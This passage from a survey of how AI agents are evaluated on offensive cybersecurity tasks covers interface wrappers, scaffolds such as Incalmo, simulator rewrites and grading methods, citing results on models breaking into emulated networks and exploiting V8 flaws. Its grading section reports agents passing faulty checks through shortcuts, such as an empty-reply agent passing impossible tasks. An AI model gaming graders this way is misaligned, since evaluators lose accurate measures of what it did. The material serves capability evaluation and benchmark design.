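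The wrapper gives the agent more actions only when a time limit ends the run. With a limit of 40 turns, the agent gets 40 actions either way, and the wrapper just shortens the run from 3,200 seconds to 880. If each action costs five cents and the budget is $3, the agent gets 60 actions either way. Even under a time limit, more actions don't always mean more solved tasks, since an agent that has misunderstood the problem may just use the 237 extra actions to repeat its mistake.

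Batching saves time by letting the agent request several commands at once. If the agent thinks for 20 seconds before each request, three 60-second scans take 240 seconds when requested separately. Requested together, they take 200 seconds if they run in turn and 80 seconds if they run side by side. Agents with an ordinary shell can often batch commands themselves by chaining them. However, the agent can't use the first result to choose the second scan, so batching suits commands that don't depend on each other.

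Caching is safe when the result can't have changed. Decompiling the same file twice should give the same text, so a wrapper can store the first result and return it immediately the next time. Caching a login attempt or a network scan is unsafe because the target may have changed since the last one. Caches also shouldn't carry over between runs. In CTF-Dojo, tasks that generate their own flags get a new one for every run, so a shared cache could give an agent the flag from another run.

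A fast reset usually restores a saved copy of the target instead of rebuilding it. During a ten-minute rebuild, the agent in the example could have taken about seven actions on the original interface or 27 on the wrapped one, so slow resets matter more as everything else gets faster. The evaluator can also stop the clock during resets.

The evidence for these techniques is limited. Papers tend to report how many seconds a wrapper saves, which is easy to measure. Controlled comparisons of the same agent's scores on slow and fast versions of one interface are much harder to find, especially for caching, batching and resets. The case for these three rests mostly on engineering judgment and arithmetic like the above.

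Some waits are also part of the task. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, collected advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. They recommend representing how long actions take, because scanning a network or restoring a service can take minutes while the other side keeps acting. If a defender checks the logs every four minutes, the agent in the example gets three actions between checks on the original interface and almost 11 on the wrapped one, which makes the defender look much slower than it is.

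One solution is to skip the wait but still count it on a simulated clock. The main version of *NetForge RL* does something similar. An exploit takes five or six units of simulated time, during which the defender can cut off the target and cancel the exploit, but the simulator jumps from one event to the next instead of waiting in real time.

### Running many copies at once

EnIGMA ran its tasks one after another and took one to three days to finish a set of more than 300. EnIGMA+, the version that Zhuo and colleagues built for Cyber-Zero, finishes the set in under five hours. It runs the tasks in parallel and gives each container its own network interface so they don't interfere with one another. This saves the evaluator time but doesn't give an agent more actions within a run.

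Zhuo and colleagues say that EnIGMA+ maintains the fidelity of the evaluation. This is hard to tell from their main results, which all come from EnIGMA+ and include no comparison with the old scaffold. They also replaced a $3 limit per task with a limit of 40 turns and used the simpler summariser. If a model scored differently on the two scaffolds, any of the three changes could be responsible.

Parallel copies can also cause failures. An exploit that depends on precise timing may work on a quiet machine and fail on one running 50 other tasks, so evaluators should test their setup under the load it will have during the evaluation. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues ran an automatic check three times on all 658 tasks to confirm that each container could be built and that its service responded, and 650 passed every time. Rerunning a full solution, as Cybench does, is a stronger check because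 a service can respond and still be impossible to break into as intended.

If every run has to use the same outside server, as in a live competition, extra containers don't help, but a wrapper can queue requests and send them at a rate the server accepts. CTFusion, a system for testing agents on live competitions, places a proxy between the agents and the scoring server. But some limits are there to keep attackers out. If a login page locks an account after five wrong passwords, getting around that lock is part of the attack, and a wrapper that removes it makes the target easier.

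The two configuration files in Inspect Cyber, the AI Security Institute's package, make such choices easier to see and repeat. The package can also produce several variants of the same evaluation, for example with different prompts or agent tools, so an evaluator could run the original and wrapped interfaces as two variants of one task.

### Replacing a slow simulator: MiniCAGE

When the whole environment is slow, builders sometimes rewrite it. CybORG is a simulator for training agents to defend networks. Its best-known scenario, CAGE 2, has 13 machines, and an attacker tries to work through them to reach an important server. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found CybORG slow and hard to debug, partly because its designers had built it with a later move to more realistic systems in mind. Their replacement, MiniCAGE, keeps the basic rules but drops the bulky files and complex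 processes. It ran about 15 to 950 times faster, depending on the number of games, with the largest speedup at 100 games in parallel on a single processor. Another rewrite, *NASimJax* (2026), is a simulator for agents that attack networks, and reports up to 80 times the throughput of existing simulators.

Emerson and colleagues checked MiniCAGE against the original simulator using three scripted defenders and two scripted attackers. They ran each of the six pairings for 500 games of 100 steps in both simulators. The total rewards from the two simulators had a correlation of 1.00 and agreed within their standard errors.

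These results are good evidence that the two simulators score these scripts alike. The agreement between the actual reward values is more informative than the correlation, which would also be 1.00 if MiniCAGE doubled every reward. Six points will also correlate strongly if one defender does far worse than the others in both versions, even if the details differ. Emerson and colleagues say that the scripts together explore every situation and action, but a trained agent or a language model may still combine actions in ways that no script does.

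MiniCAGE also changes what the defender sees and does. In the original, a defender planting a decoy, a fake service meant to distract the attacker, has to choose which kind, and some machines have four options. MiniCAGE has one decoy action per machine and automatically uses the strongest decoy. It also gives the defender extra information about scans and the decoys already in place. MiniCAGE therefore can't be used to test whether an agent can choose a good decoy, however closely its rewards match the original's. In Incalmo, a layer that turns a model's high-level instructions into detailed attack commands, software makes many more of these choices.

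Differences like these are easy to overlook. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses MiniCAGE and describes its observations and actions as identical to the original's, which contradicts Emerson and colleagues' own description. Keeping a short list of known differences next to the code might prevent this.

*NetForge RL* has a fast version that runs about 250,000 steps a second across thousands of parallel games, while a single copy of the full simulator runs about 144. The paper doesn't present this as a speed-up, because the fast version does less work in each step. The two versions match on the state of the machines, the rewards and the timing of actions, but the defender sees an encoded summary of the security logs in the full version and a single alert level for each machine in the fast one. An agent trained in one version can't be moved to the other,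 so the paper recommends the fast version only for jobs such as debugging the training code.

### An equivalence test

Comparing rewards alone is not enough to show that two interfaces are equivalent. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a fast simulator against a realistic system on what the agent observes, which actions are possible, how the system changes after each action, and what counts as success. They point to NASimEmu, which lets the same agent connect to either a simulator or a network of virtual machines through one interface. The same approach can be applied to wrappers in five steps.

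1. Write down what the wrapper is meant to change, such as the waiting time, and what has to stay the same. Anything that makes a choice for the agent goes on the list of changes.
2. Replay the reference solution through both interfaces from the same starting state. Compare the state of the target after each step as well as the final verdict, because two different routes can end with the same flag.
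3. Replay known failures, such as a wrong flag, an exploit against a patched target, or a password guess after the account has locked. They should fail through both. A wrapper that quietly retries failed commands could pass step 2 and still turn an unreliable exploit into a reliable one.
4. Try the cases that made the wrapper necessary: an output longer than the limit, a program that waits for input, and a command that the agent interrupts halfway.
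5. Run a small sample of agents on the original interface. Scripts only follow routes that somebody has thought of, and GPT-4o's missing newline is the sort of problem that no reference solution would reveal.

For a simulator, the original in step 2 is a network of real software. *COHORT* (2026), which tests network defences on such a network, points out that simulators can't show the side effects of real configuration changes. For example, a new firewall rule that blocks an attacker might also cut off the company's email, but a simulator won't show this unless somebody programmed it in.

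In step 5, the agents should first get the same number of actions on both interfaces, with enough time to use them all. A difference in results suggests that the wrapper changed what the agents could see or do. Then giving them equal time, rather than equal actions, shows the effect of the extra speed. If both limits change at once, the two effects can't be separated.

Only large problems will show up in a small sample. If an agent passes 10 of 20 tasks on each interface, and the runs are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points, so the wrapper could still be raising or lowering the pass rate by a lot. Using the same tasks on both interfaces and repeating each one several times narrows the margin. Reading the transcripts of tasks whose results differ between the interfaces often helps more, because a truncated output or a hung session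 is easy to recognise there.

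## How much does the interface alone change the score?

With the model held fixed, a new interface can raise the number of networks an agent breaks into from 3 to 37 out of 40, or it can move a pass rate by a single percentage point. The effect depends largely on whether the interface does part of the agent's work. A persistent terminal only relays commands and output, so the agent still has to know what to type. Other interfaces let the agent ask for a result, such as control of a machine, and software works out the commands, which moves part of the skill being tested from the model into the software.

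### Incalmo and MHBench

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) measured the jump from 3 to 37. Its benchmark, MHBench, consists of 40 emulated networks, each with 22 to 50 machines running real software. The researchers designed ten of the layouts by hand, partly from reports of real breaches, and generated the other 30 with an algorithm. The goal is to steal data in ten of the networks and take full control of key machines in the other 30. One network imitates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers got in through a web server, found passwords stored in plain text and used them to reach 48 databases. All the flaws are of publicly known kinds, and nobody defends the networks.

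Singer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two interfaces to these networks. The first, which had done best among the existing systems they tried, was a shell on a machine with standard attack tools, plus a prompt they had written with a security expert at a leading AI developer. The second was Incalmo, which lets the model request five kinds of task: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for information, and copy data out. Specialist software with no language model in it carries out each request. If the model asks to move to a particular machine, the software looks up the machine's known flaws, picks a matching exploit from a library, runs it and sets up a lasting connection. The model can also query Incalmo for what the attack has found so far and for possible routes to a target.

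Each system had five trials of 75 minutes on every network.

| Result with Sonnet 4 | Shell and expert prompt | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with at least one target captured in any trial | 3 | 37 |
| Networks with at least one target captured in every trial | 0 | 28 |
| Networks with at least half the targets captured across the trials | 0 | 21 |
| Networks with all targets captured across the trials | 0 | 9 |

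The headline figures use the most lenient of the four measures, which counts a network as a success if the agent captures at least one target in any of five trials. But the gap is large on all four. The three networks where Incalmo failed had to be scanned from both outside and inside, and the model didn't seem to understand that the two scans could give different results.

To find out why the shell agents failed, Singer and colleagues compared logs from ten of the networks with reference solutions. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the goal, such as attacks on services with no exploitable flaw. When an agent chose a useful step, it sometimes got the commands wrong, and a failed exploit on one machine kept it from discovering anything behind that machine. Successful break-ins were often fragile because the agent kept rerunning the exploit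 to issue commands instead of setting up a lasting connection. Long outputs also filled the agent's context. In one run, one command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

A wrapper that only relays information could have shortened the list of file paths, but it couldn't have corrected a wrong exploit, because that requires knowledge of the flaw.

### Which parts of Incalmo mattered

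Singer and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of Incalmo:

- Without the five high-level tasks, the model had to choose from 19 low-level actions, such as reading a file or exploiting one named program. It succeeded in none of ten networks, with any of ten models.
- Without access to the database and the list of routes, the models succeeded in one to five fewer of the ten networks.
- With Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents doing all the work of the specialist software, Incalmo succeeded in none of three networks. With a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent handling only the moves between machines, it succeeded in all three.

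With the low-level actions, the models succeeded in none of the ten networks, even though those actions included ready-made exploits. But this version also had no ordinary shell, which may explain some of the failure, since the plain shell agent with Sonnet 4 succeeded in two of the same networks. The agents that replaced the specialist software were handicapped by a limit of ten interactions per task.

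The choice of model made less difference than the interface. With the full version of Incalmo, each of the ten models succeeded in six to nine of the ten networks. On the Equifax network, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 stole the contents of every database with Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 4 got a single file with a shell. Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's abstractions matter more than model size. This is a fair reading of their data, but it applies to models from 2024 and 2025 on networks whose flaws the software could already exploit.

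The narrow range also makes Incalmo poorly suited to ranking models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes this problem for agents in general, and varies how many of the important decisions the scaffold (which many papers call a harness) makes instead of the model. Average scores are highest when the scaffold makes all of them, but the differences between models disappear. Those differences reappear when the model makes all the decisions, though a weak model can then fail on a mechanical step and get the same score as one that made a bad decision.

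### A score for a system

Sonnet 4 scored 37 out of 40 with Incalmo, which supplied an exploit library, a route finder and software for controlling captured machines. That score doesn't show that Sonnet 4 could write or run those exploits itself, and the 3 out of 40 suggests that it usually couldn't. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, compared Incalmo to a translator that turns the model's thoughts into commands. This understates Incalmo's role, because a translator doesn't normally decide which exploit to use. The same team built both the toolkit and the benchmark, so the library may suit these networks better than networks built by others.

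The model still contributed something. Caldera, an attack tool with over 1,000 actions and no language model, made little progress on the ten networks, and in some runs it attacked its own machine. A better test would keep Incalmo's software and replace the model with a fixed script or random choices. Like the random agent in NetSecGame, this baseline would show how many of the 37 successes need a good planner.

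The score for the whole system is arguably the one that matters, because real users build systems like this too. Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* offers some evidence, quoting an account of a large real attack, carried out with little human intervention, in which the attackers' model had access to a wide range of software tools. Incalmo's code is also public, so an attacker doesn't have to write it. In 2025, an evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 only with a shell would have badly underestimated how dangerous it could be in somebody's hands.

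This reply works for risk assessment if the attackers in question would use such a layer. Happe and Cito (2026) say in *Cochise* that malicious users typically use existing attack tools rather than build their own, which makes a public toolkit more relevant than a private one of the same quality. The reply doesn't work if the evaluator wants to know what the model can do, or which of two models knows more about security. Answering those questions requires a score from an interface that leaves the security decisions to the model.

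A low score has the same ambiguity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a developer's results on 50 of Irregular's capture-the-flag challenges and calls the model's attack skills "competent but clearly bounded". It also says a stronger scaffold could raise the score materially, so someone else may get past those limits with the same model.

### When the wrapper mostly carries information

Interface changes usually have smaller effects when the software adds no security expertise, but they can raise or lower the score. The Cybench results for the persistent terminal and web search come from a 2024 comparison of four scaffolds by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 40.

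| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with written reflection and planning | 7 | 7 |
| Commands only, without the written planning | 6 | 5 |
| Persistent terminal | 8 | 4 |
| Web search added | 8 | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the terminal and web search let an agent do more but also complicate its job. A model that handles them badly, as GPT-4o did with the newline, can therefore score lower with them than without them. Most of the score differences are only one or two tasks, though.

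The effect of a scaffold still varies with the model in 2026. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares scaffolds on general agent tasks and checks the differences against the variation between identical reruns. Some scaffolds raise the pass rate of some models, but none is consistently best. This suggests that an evaluator can't measure a scaffold's benefit on one model and add it to the scores of others.

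By contrast, the scaffold hardly mattered in *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on finding and repairing planted flaws in 353 software projects. *SecProbe* ran every model in two general-purpose scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2, with the same time limit and machine resources, and graded each repair once after the agent had stopped. The three models with the highest pass rates did slightly better with Terminus-2.

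| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Terminus-2 | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 26.9% | 28.3% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.2% | 26.1% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 23.8% | 24.9% | 4 |

Differences of three to five tasks out of 353 could easily be chance, and the ranking of the nine models stayed broadly the same. But the comparison between scaffolds also depended on how repairs were scored. A repair passes only if it meets every requirement, and when Luo and colleagues averaged the partial scores instead, mini-SWE-agent scored higher. Both scaffolds give the agent a command line and leave the security work to the model, which probably explains their similar results.

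Two general-purpose scaffolds can still produce very different scores if one makes the agent work longer. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5 in three ordinary coding agents on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 vulnerable web applications, with a limit of $0.75 per attempt. Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. None of the three has special security features, but OpenCode and Pi stopped exploring earlier than Codex on many failed attempts and spent less than half as much money.

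Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, found a similar spread when they ran one mid-level model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. It solved between 7 and 15, depending on the scaffold. The agent that solved 7 had a cap of $10 and 100 turns per task and issued 386 commands in total, while one of the two that solved 15 issued 8,370. Because the agents did such different amounts of work, the scores give little evidence of which scaffold presents information better.

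A bad connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can lower the score even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the same scaffold scored 19.1% on a benchmark of general tasks when connected with a minimal adapter, and 73.4% with a full one. So a wrapper can have a large effect without supplying any expertise, because an agent that can't properly access the task will fail whatever it knows.

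### Working through a graphical browser

A graphical interface might have a similar effect. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look at a screen, click and type. The agents worked on a Linux desktop with the usual security tools installed. They attempted 36 web challenges, with 26 from NYU CTF Bench, eight from Cybench and two from InterCode-CTF.

No model solved more than four tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, ahead of the newer Claude 4 Opus, which solved one or two, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which solved none. Ren and colleagues also varied what the agents saw. In some runs, they saw only a screenshot, while other runs added a text outline of the page's elements or put numbered labels on the parts of the screen. The format made no statistically significant difference, and the researchers conclude that reasoning, planning and tool use limit the agents more than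 perception does.

The experiment doesn't settle how much the interface alone changes the score. With 36 tasks and so few successes, only a very large difference between formats would show up. All three formats required the agent to act through the screen, so comparing them can't show how much clicking and typing affected the score. A better comparison would run the same models on the same 36 tasks with an ordinary shell, which should be possible because all three source benchmarks already have text-based versions. Without that comparison, the low scores could reflect weak security skills, clumsy use of the mouse or both. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do through a browser.

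### Do stronger models still gain from specialist layers?

Stronger models can do without Incalmo on some networks where their predecessors needed it. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only a shell and standard tools, stole all the simulated personal data from the Equifax network in two of five trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a year older, had failed in all five. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the flaw at once and wrote a working exploit without looking it up, which was one of the jobs Incalmo's software had done for earlier models. But it still couldn't make progress without Incalmo on five of the nine networks tested.

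Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, got further without Incalmo's specialist layer than shell agents had a year earlier, when they captured almost nothing. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave it a general attack scaffold and one hour on each of eight MHBench scenarios. With no defenders present, it captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag in the four small and medium-sized scenarios. The difference between this result and Incalmo's doesn't measure the interface's effect, because some of the scenarios were much smaller than the original networks and the researchers didn't run Opus 4.6 with Incalmo.

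In a separate test on a 15-machine network, letting Opus 4.6 create other agents to help didn't raise its score. It captured 14 of 27 flags with or without them, while the older Opus 4.5 captured eight at best.

Specialist layers also seem to add less on web applications with newer models. On XBOW, Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex with the published scores of two specialist systems that used similar models. MAPTA, which divides the work among several agents, scored 76.9% with GPT-5, while Codex averaged 67.3%. PentestGPT V2, which adds structured memory and a search over possible attacks, scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, while Codex scored 79.8%. The gap fell from 9.6 points to 5.2. Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 92.3%, slightly above the 91% published for PentestGPT V2 with Claude Opus 4.5.

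These figures don't prove that better models narrowed the gap, because the specialist system changed along with the model. Dhakal and colleagues also took the specialist scores from other papers and had to repair about 40 of the targets before running their own tests. Still, the results show how easily a better model or a second attempt can be mistaken for a better scaffold. Codex with GPT-5 solved 77.9% of the tasks in at least one of two passes, a point above MAPTA. The two passes cost about $55 and MAPTA's run cost $21, so the specialist layer may have been more useful for saving money than for solving extra tasks.

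Some attempts to supply expertise lower scores. Two security-specific prompts made Codex worse in Dhakal and colleagues' tests. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 specialist systems with two plain coding agents, all running on DeepSeek V3.2, and the plain agents beat most of the specialists. Removing the knowledge base improved three of the six systems tested this way, and one rose from 42 points to 57. The knowledge base had often returned advice that didn't fit the target and led the agent to try the wrong approach. It helped reliably only when it contained tested exploits for specific known flaws, which is close to what Incalmo's library provides.

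On easier tasks, a frontier model may not need any of this. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved a whole set of capture-the-flag challenges that people had generally struggled with, even with AI assistance. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the total cost was less than $20.

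But tasks like these can't show whether a better scaffold would still help, because there is no room left for the score to rise. The same problem can make scaffolds seem to matter less for stronger models on software-engineering benchmarks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores of 23% to 39% for GPT-4o in different scaffolds, and a narrower range of 73% to 78% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But on SWE-bench Pro, where scores are lower, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports 45.9% for Opus 4.5 in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues avoided using a frontier model in their five-scaffold comparison because it would have solved the easier tasks in every scaffold and hidden the differences.

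Happe and Cito ask whether specialist security scaffolds are a temporary fix for weak models. Their scaffold, Cochise, has only 630 lines of code. One part plans the attack and hands out tasks, and another carries out each task with a fresh memory. With either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7, Cochise took over all three sections of a Windows test network in three of five runs. In pilot runs, the even simpler mini-SWE-agent broke in but didn't get through the later stages. They caution that this result comes from one pairing of model and scaffold at one point in time. They expect a given task to need less scaffolding as models improve, but point to earlier work in which extra layers helped smaller models attack networks of several machines. Many organisations use smaller models for cost or privacy reasons, so specialist layers could remain useful to them even if frontier models no longer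 need them.

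## What should count as success, and who or what should grade it?

Even with the model, scaffold and interface fixed, the score depends on what a run must achieve and how the evaluator checks it. Cybersecurity benchmarks mostly use four kinds of grader.

| Grader | What it can miss | What it can wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on a flag | All progress short of the flag | A flag that the agent got without using the skill under test |
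| Program that checks the state of the system | A successful result that its author didn't foresee | Something that merely looks like the result |
| List of checkpoints | Progress along a route that isn't on the list | Easy steps that lead nowhere |
| Language model that reads the record of the run | An event buried in a long record | A sensible plan that didn't work |

Evaluators often combine these graders. A checklist defines what earns credit, but a person, a program or a language model still has to decide whether the agent completed each item.

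### Flags and system states

A long random flag is easy to check and hard to guess, but it doesn't show how the agent got it, which is why ExploitGym also uses a judge. *CyberBinGym* (2026), in which agents attack compiled programs without seeing the source code, scores the crash and the flag separately and also checks how the agent got the flag. Loose matching is another problem. Cybench counts a flag that appears in any command's output, so an agent could print it among thousands of other lines, fail to notice it and still pass.

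Some attacks, such as taking a website offline, have no natural flag, so a program has to check for their effect on the system. These checks are easy to get wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes faulty checks in CVE-Bench, the set of critical web flaws. One of its attacks makes a database pause and infers the contents from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, which can appear there without running, and this overstated performance by 32.5%. Another check was meant to show that the agent had tricked the web application into connecting to a forbidden server, but agents could pass it by connecting to the server themselves. Preventing this lowered their success rates by 10%. The researchers had become suspicious because agents consistently passed this check in trial runs.

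A check of the final state can pass an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some requests are impossible, and an agent passes those tasks by leaving the records unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent giving empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks. A test of cyber defence would have the same problem if it checked only that the website still worked at the end.

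### ExploitBench's ladder

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, use programs to check the intermediate steps of an attack as well as its result. They divide the exploitation of a V8 flaw into 16 capabilities on five levels:

- **Reaching the flaw:** the agent's input runs the faulty code.
- **Triggering it:** the input makes the vulnerable version fail in a way that the patched version doesn't.
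- **Control inside the sandbox:** the agent can manipulate memory, but only within V8's heap sandbox.
- **Control outside the sandbox:** the agent can read or change memory elsewhere in the program, or find out where important parts of it are.
- **Taking over:** the agent redirects the program and finally runs its own code.

The grader checks whether an agent can read memory by placing a random value there and testing whether the agent's code returns it. The agent gets credit only if its code works in all three rounds, each with the memory arranged differently, so an address copied from an earlier attempt will fail. To prove it can run its own code, the agent must give the program's main thread a random name, which JavaScript alone can't do.

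The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each level in at least one of three runs. The last column counts only code execution.

| Model | Reached | Triggered | Inside sandbox | Outside sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
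| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass/fail test of code execution would have given eight of the nine models zero. Grading by levels shows that Haiku 4.5 rarely triggered a flaw, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often gained control inside the sandbox but never got out. Reaching the lowest level is almost no evidence of skill, because the agent receives the patch, which shows where the faulty code is.

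Lee and Brumley report no measurement of how often their grader agrees with human experts. They relied on an automatic audit of the records and manual spot checks. The grader is deterministic, so the same submission under the same random settings always gets the same result, but that result can still be wrong. For example, flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler often produce incorrect code without a crash, so an agent can trigger one and get no credit. Exploits that work in only two rounds out of three also get no credit, nor do those that run code on a different thread. Lee and Brumley accept these omissions because they want to know how close an agent gets to a realistic browser attack. They consider ExploitGym's flag more suitable for counting how many flaws allow any code execution.

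Newer models have probably overtaken these results from May 2026. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists 0.780 for Claude Fable 5 and describes it as the share of challenges in which the model captures the target. But the leaderboard reproduced in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the average number of capabilities out of 16. If 0.780 is that kind of average, it doesn't mean that Fable 5 ran its own code on 78% of the flaws.

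### DeepRed's checkpoints

ExploitBench's checks are specific to V8, and writing similar ones for every target would take a lot of work. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to grade checkpoints instead. Its benchmark, DeepRed, has ten virtual machines from HackMyVM, a site that offers vulnerable machines for practice. The paper tests ten models, each with three attempts per machine and up to 60 steps per attempt.

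The researchers turned a public writeup of each challenge into a series of yes-or-no checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password, getting a first foothold and gaining administrator rights. After a run, one language model summarises the record and another compares the summary with the checkpoints to judge what the agent achieved, regardless of which tool it used. Every completed checkpoint counts equally.

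GPT-5.1 Codex Max had the best average, completing 35% of the checkpoints. MiniMax-M1 came next with 22%, and Nemotron-3 Nano came last with 5%. The 35% measures progress, not the share of challenges solved. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines.

DeepRed also left out the most expensive models by capping prices at $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview solves 73% of its expert-level CTF tasks. The tasks are different, but it would be a mistake to read 35% as the limit of what AI could do in April 2026.

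To check the grading, four people labelled 60 records, with two people on each. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when agents fail most checkpoints. If they complete 20% of them, a judge that marks every checkpoint as failed agrees with a perfect human grader 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

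The human graders had an average kappa of 0.78 with one another. The best automatic combination, with Gemini 3 Flash summarising and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging, came close, with a kappa of 0.72 with the humans, although choosing the best of 12 combinations on the same records probably inflates that figure a little. With Grok 4.1 Fast as the summariser, kappa was negative for all four judges, including Sonnet 4.6. The summaries had apparently lost or distorted the evidence, so checking the judge alone would not have revealed the problem.

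### Judges that read how the agent worked

Some requirements are hard to check with a program, such as whether an agent avoided unnecessary noise. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025), in *PentestJudge*, break such requirements into a tree whose end points are yes-or-no criteria. A language model searches the record and answers each one separately. The score for a branch is the weighted average of the items below it:

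$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose an agent meets its objective but fails the stealth requirement. It scores 0.5 if the two are weighted equally and 0.75 if the objective has three times the weight of stealth. The choice of weights is a judgment about what matters, and agreement on whether the agent met each criterion can't settle it.

Caldwell and colleagues tested the judges on three attacks by a GPT-4.1 agent on a practice network of five Windows machines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the human experts on 85% of the criteria. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong passes and wrong failures, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random answers. But on stealth and other operational security criteria, its F1 was only 0.50, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.88. Three attacks are a small sample, and the experts who supplied the correct answers had also helped write the criteria.

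Records averaged 138 tool calls, but some judges looked at only a handful before deciding that the agent had never touched an off-limits account. Others treated cracking a stolen password hash as a forbidden attempt to guess logins. Claude Sonnet 4 failed one agent for scanning too little when the criterion was about not repeating scans. More precise wording fixed the last two kinds of mistake. But judging a record can remain difficult even with clear instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a study of safety risks in agent records in which the best model was right 74.42% of the time.

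*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) presents CTFJudge, which summarises the agent's record and one expert's writeup, then compares them to score the agent on six factors: understanding of the flaw, reconnaissance, exploitation method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The CTF Competency Index is the equally weighted average of these scores. Shao and colleagues applied CTFJudge to CTFTiny, a set of 50 tasks they chose from NYU CTF Bench to be neither trivial nor nearly impossible for earlier agents.

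Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of the 50 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro had the higher index. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that Pro reasoned in a more structured way. It could also mean that the judge gives higher scores to runs that resemble the writeup. The paper doesn't report how well the judge's scores agree with those of human experts, so there is no good way to tell.

Such a judge can give credit for partial work when the environment stops the agent from finishing. In one run, the agent had to turn a file of numbers into a QR code and scan it. It produced the image, but the environment prevented the scan. CTFJudge gave it 0.75 on every factor, whereas a flag check would have given it zero, and the environment's fault would have counted as the agent's failure. The evaluator should still fix the environment and run the task again, because the agent never had a chance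 to finish.

A sensible compromise is to let programs grade whatever they can and have language models grade the rest. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, gets only 11.53% of its total score from language-model judges. Its builders test each judge's instructions on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar.

### Two agents that fail every task

Suppose two agents attempt four tasks, each with the same five checkpoints: find the services, find the flaw, get in, gain administrator rights and read the flag. Neither agent reads the flag in any task.

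| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Pass rate | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Agent B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 6/20 = 30% |

Agent A got into three of the machines and gained administrator rights on two, while agent B never got in. The pass rate doesn't capture this difference, which shows a developer that A needs help with the last step and B needs help much earlier.

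The size of the difference depends on how the evaluator divides the work into checkpoints. Suppose "find the services" becomes three checkpoints (listing them, identifying the software and recording its version), and both agents complete all three on every task. A's score rises to 20/28, or 71%, and B's to 14/28, or 50%. The agents did the same things as before, but A's score is now 1.4 times B's instead of twice as high.

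### A valid route that isn't on the list

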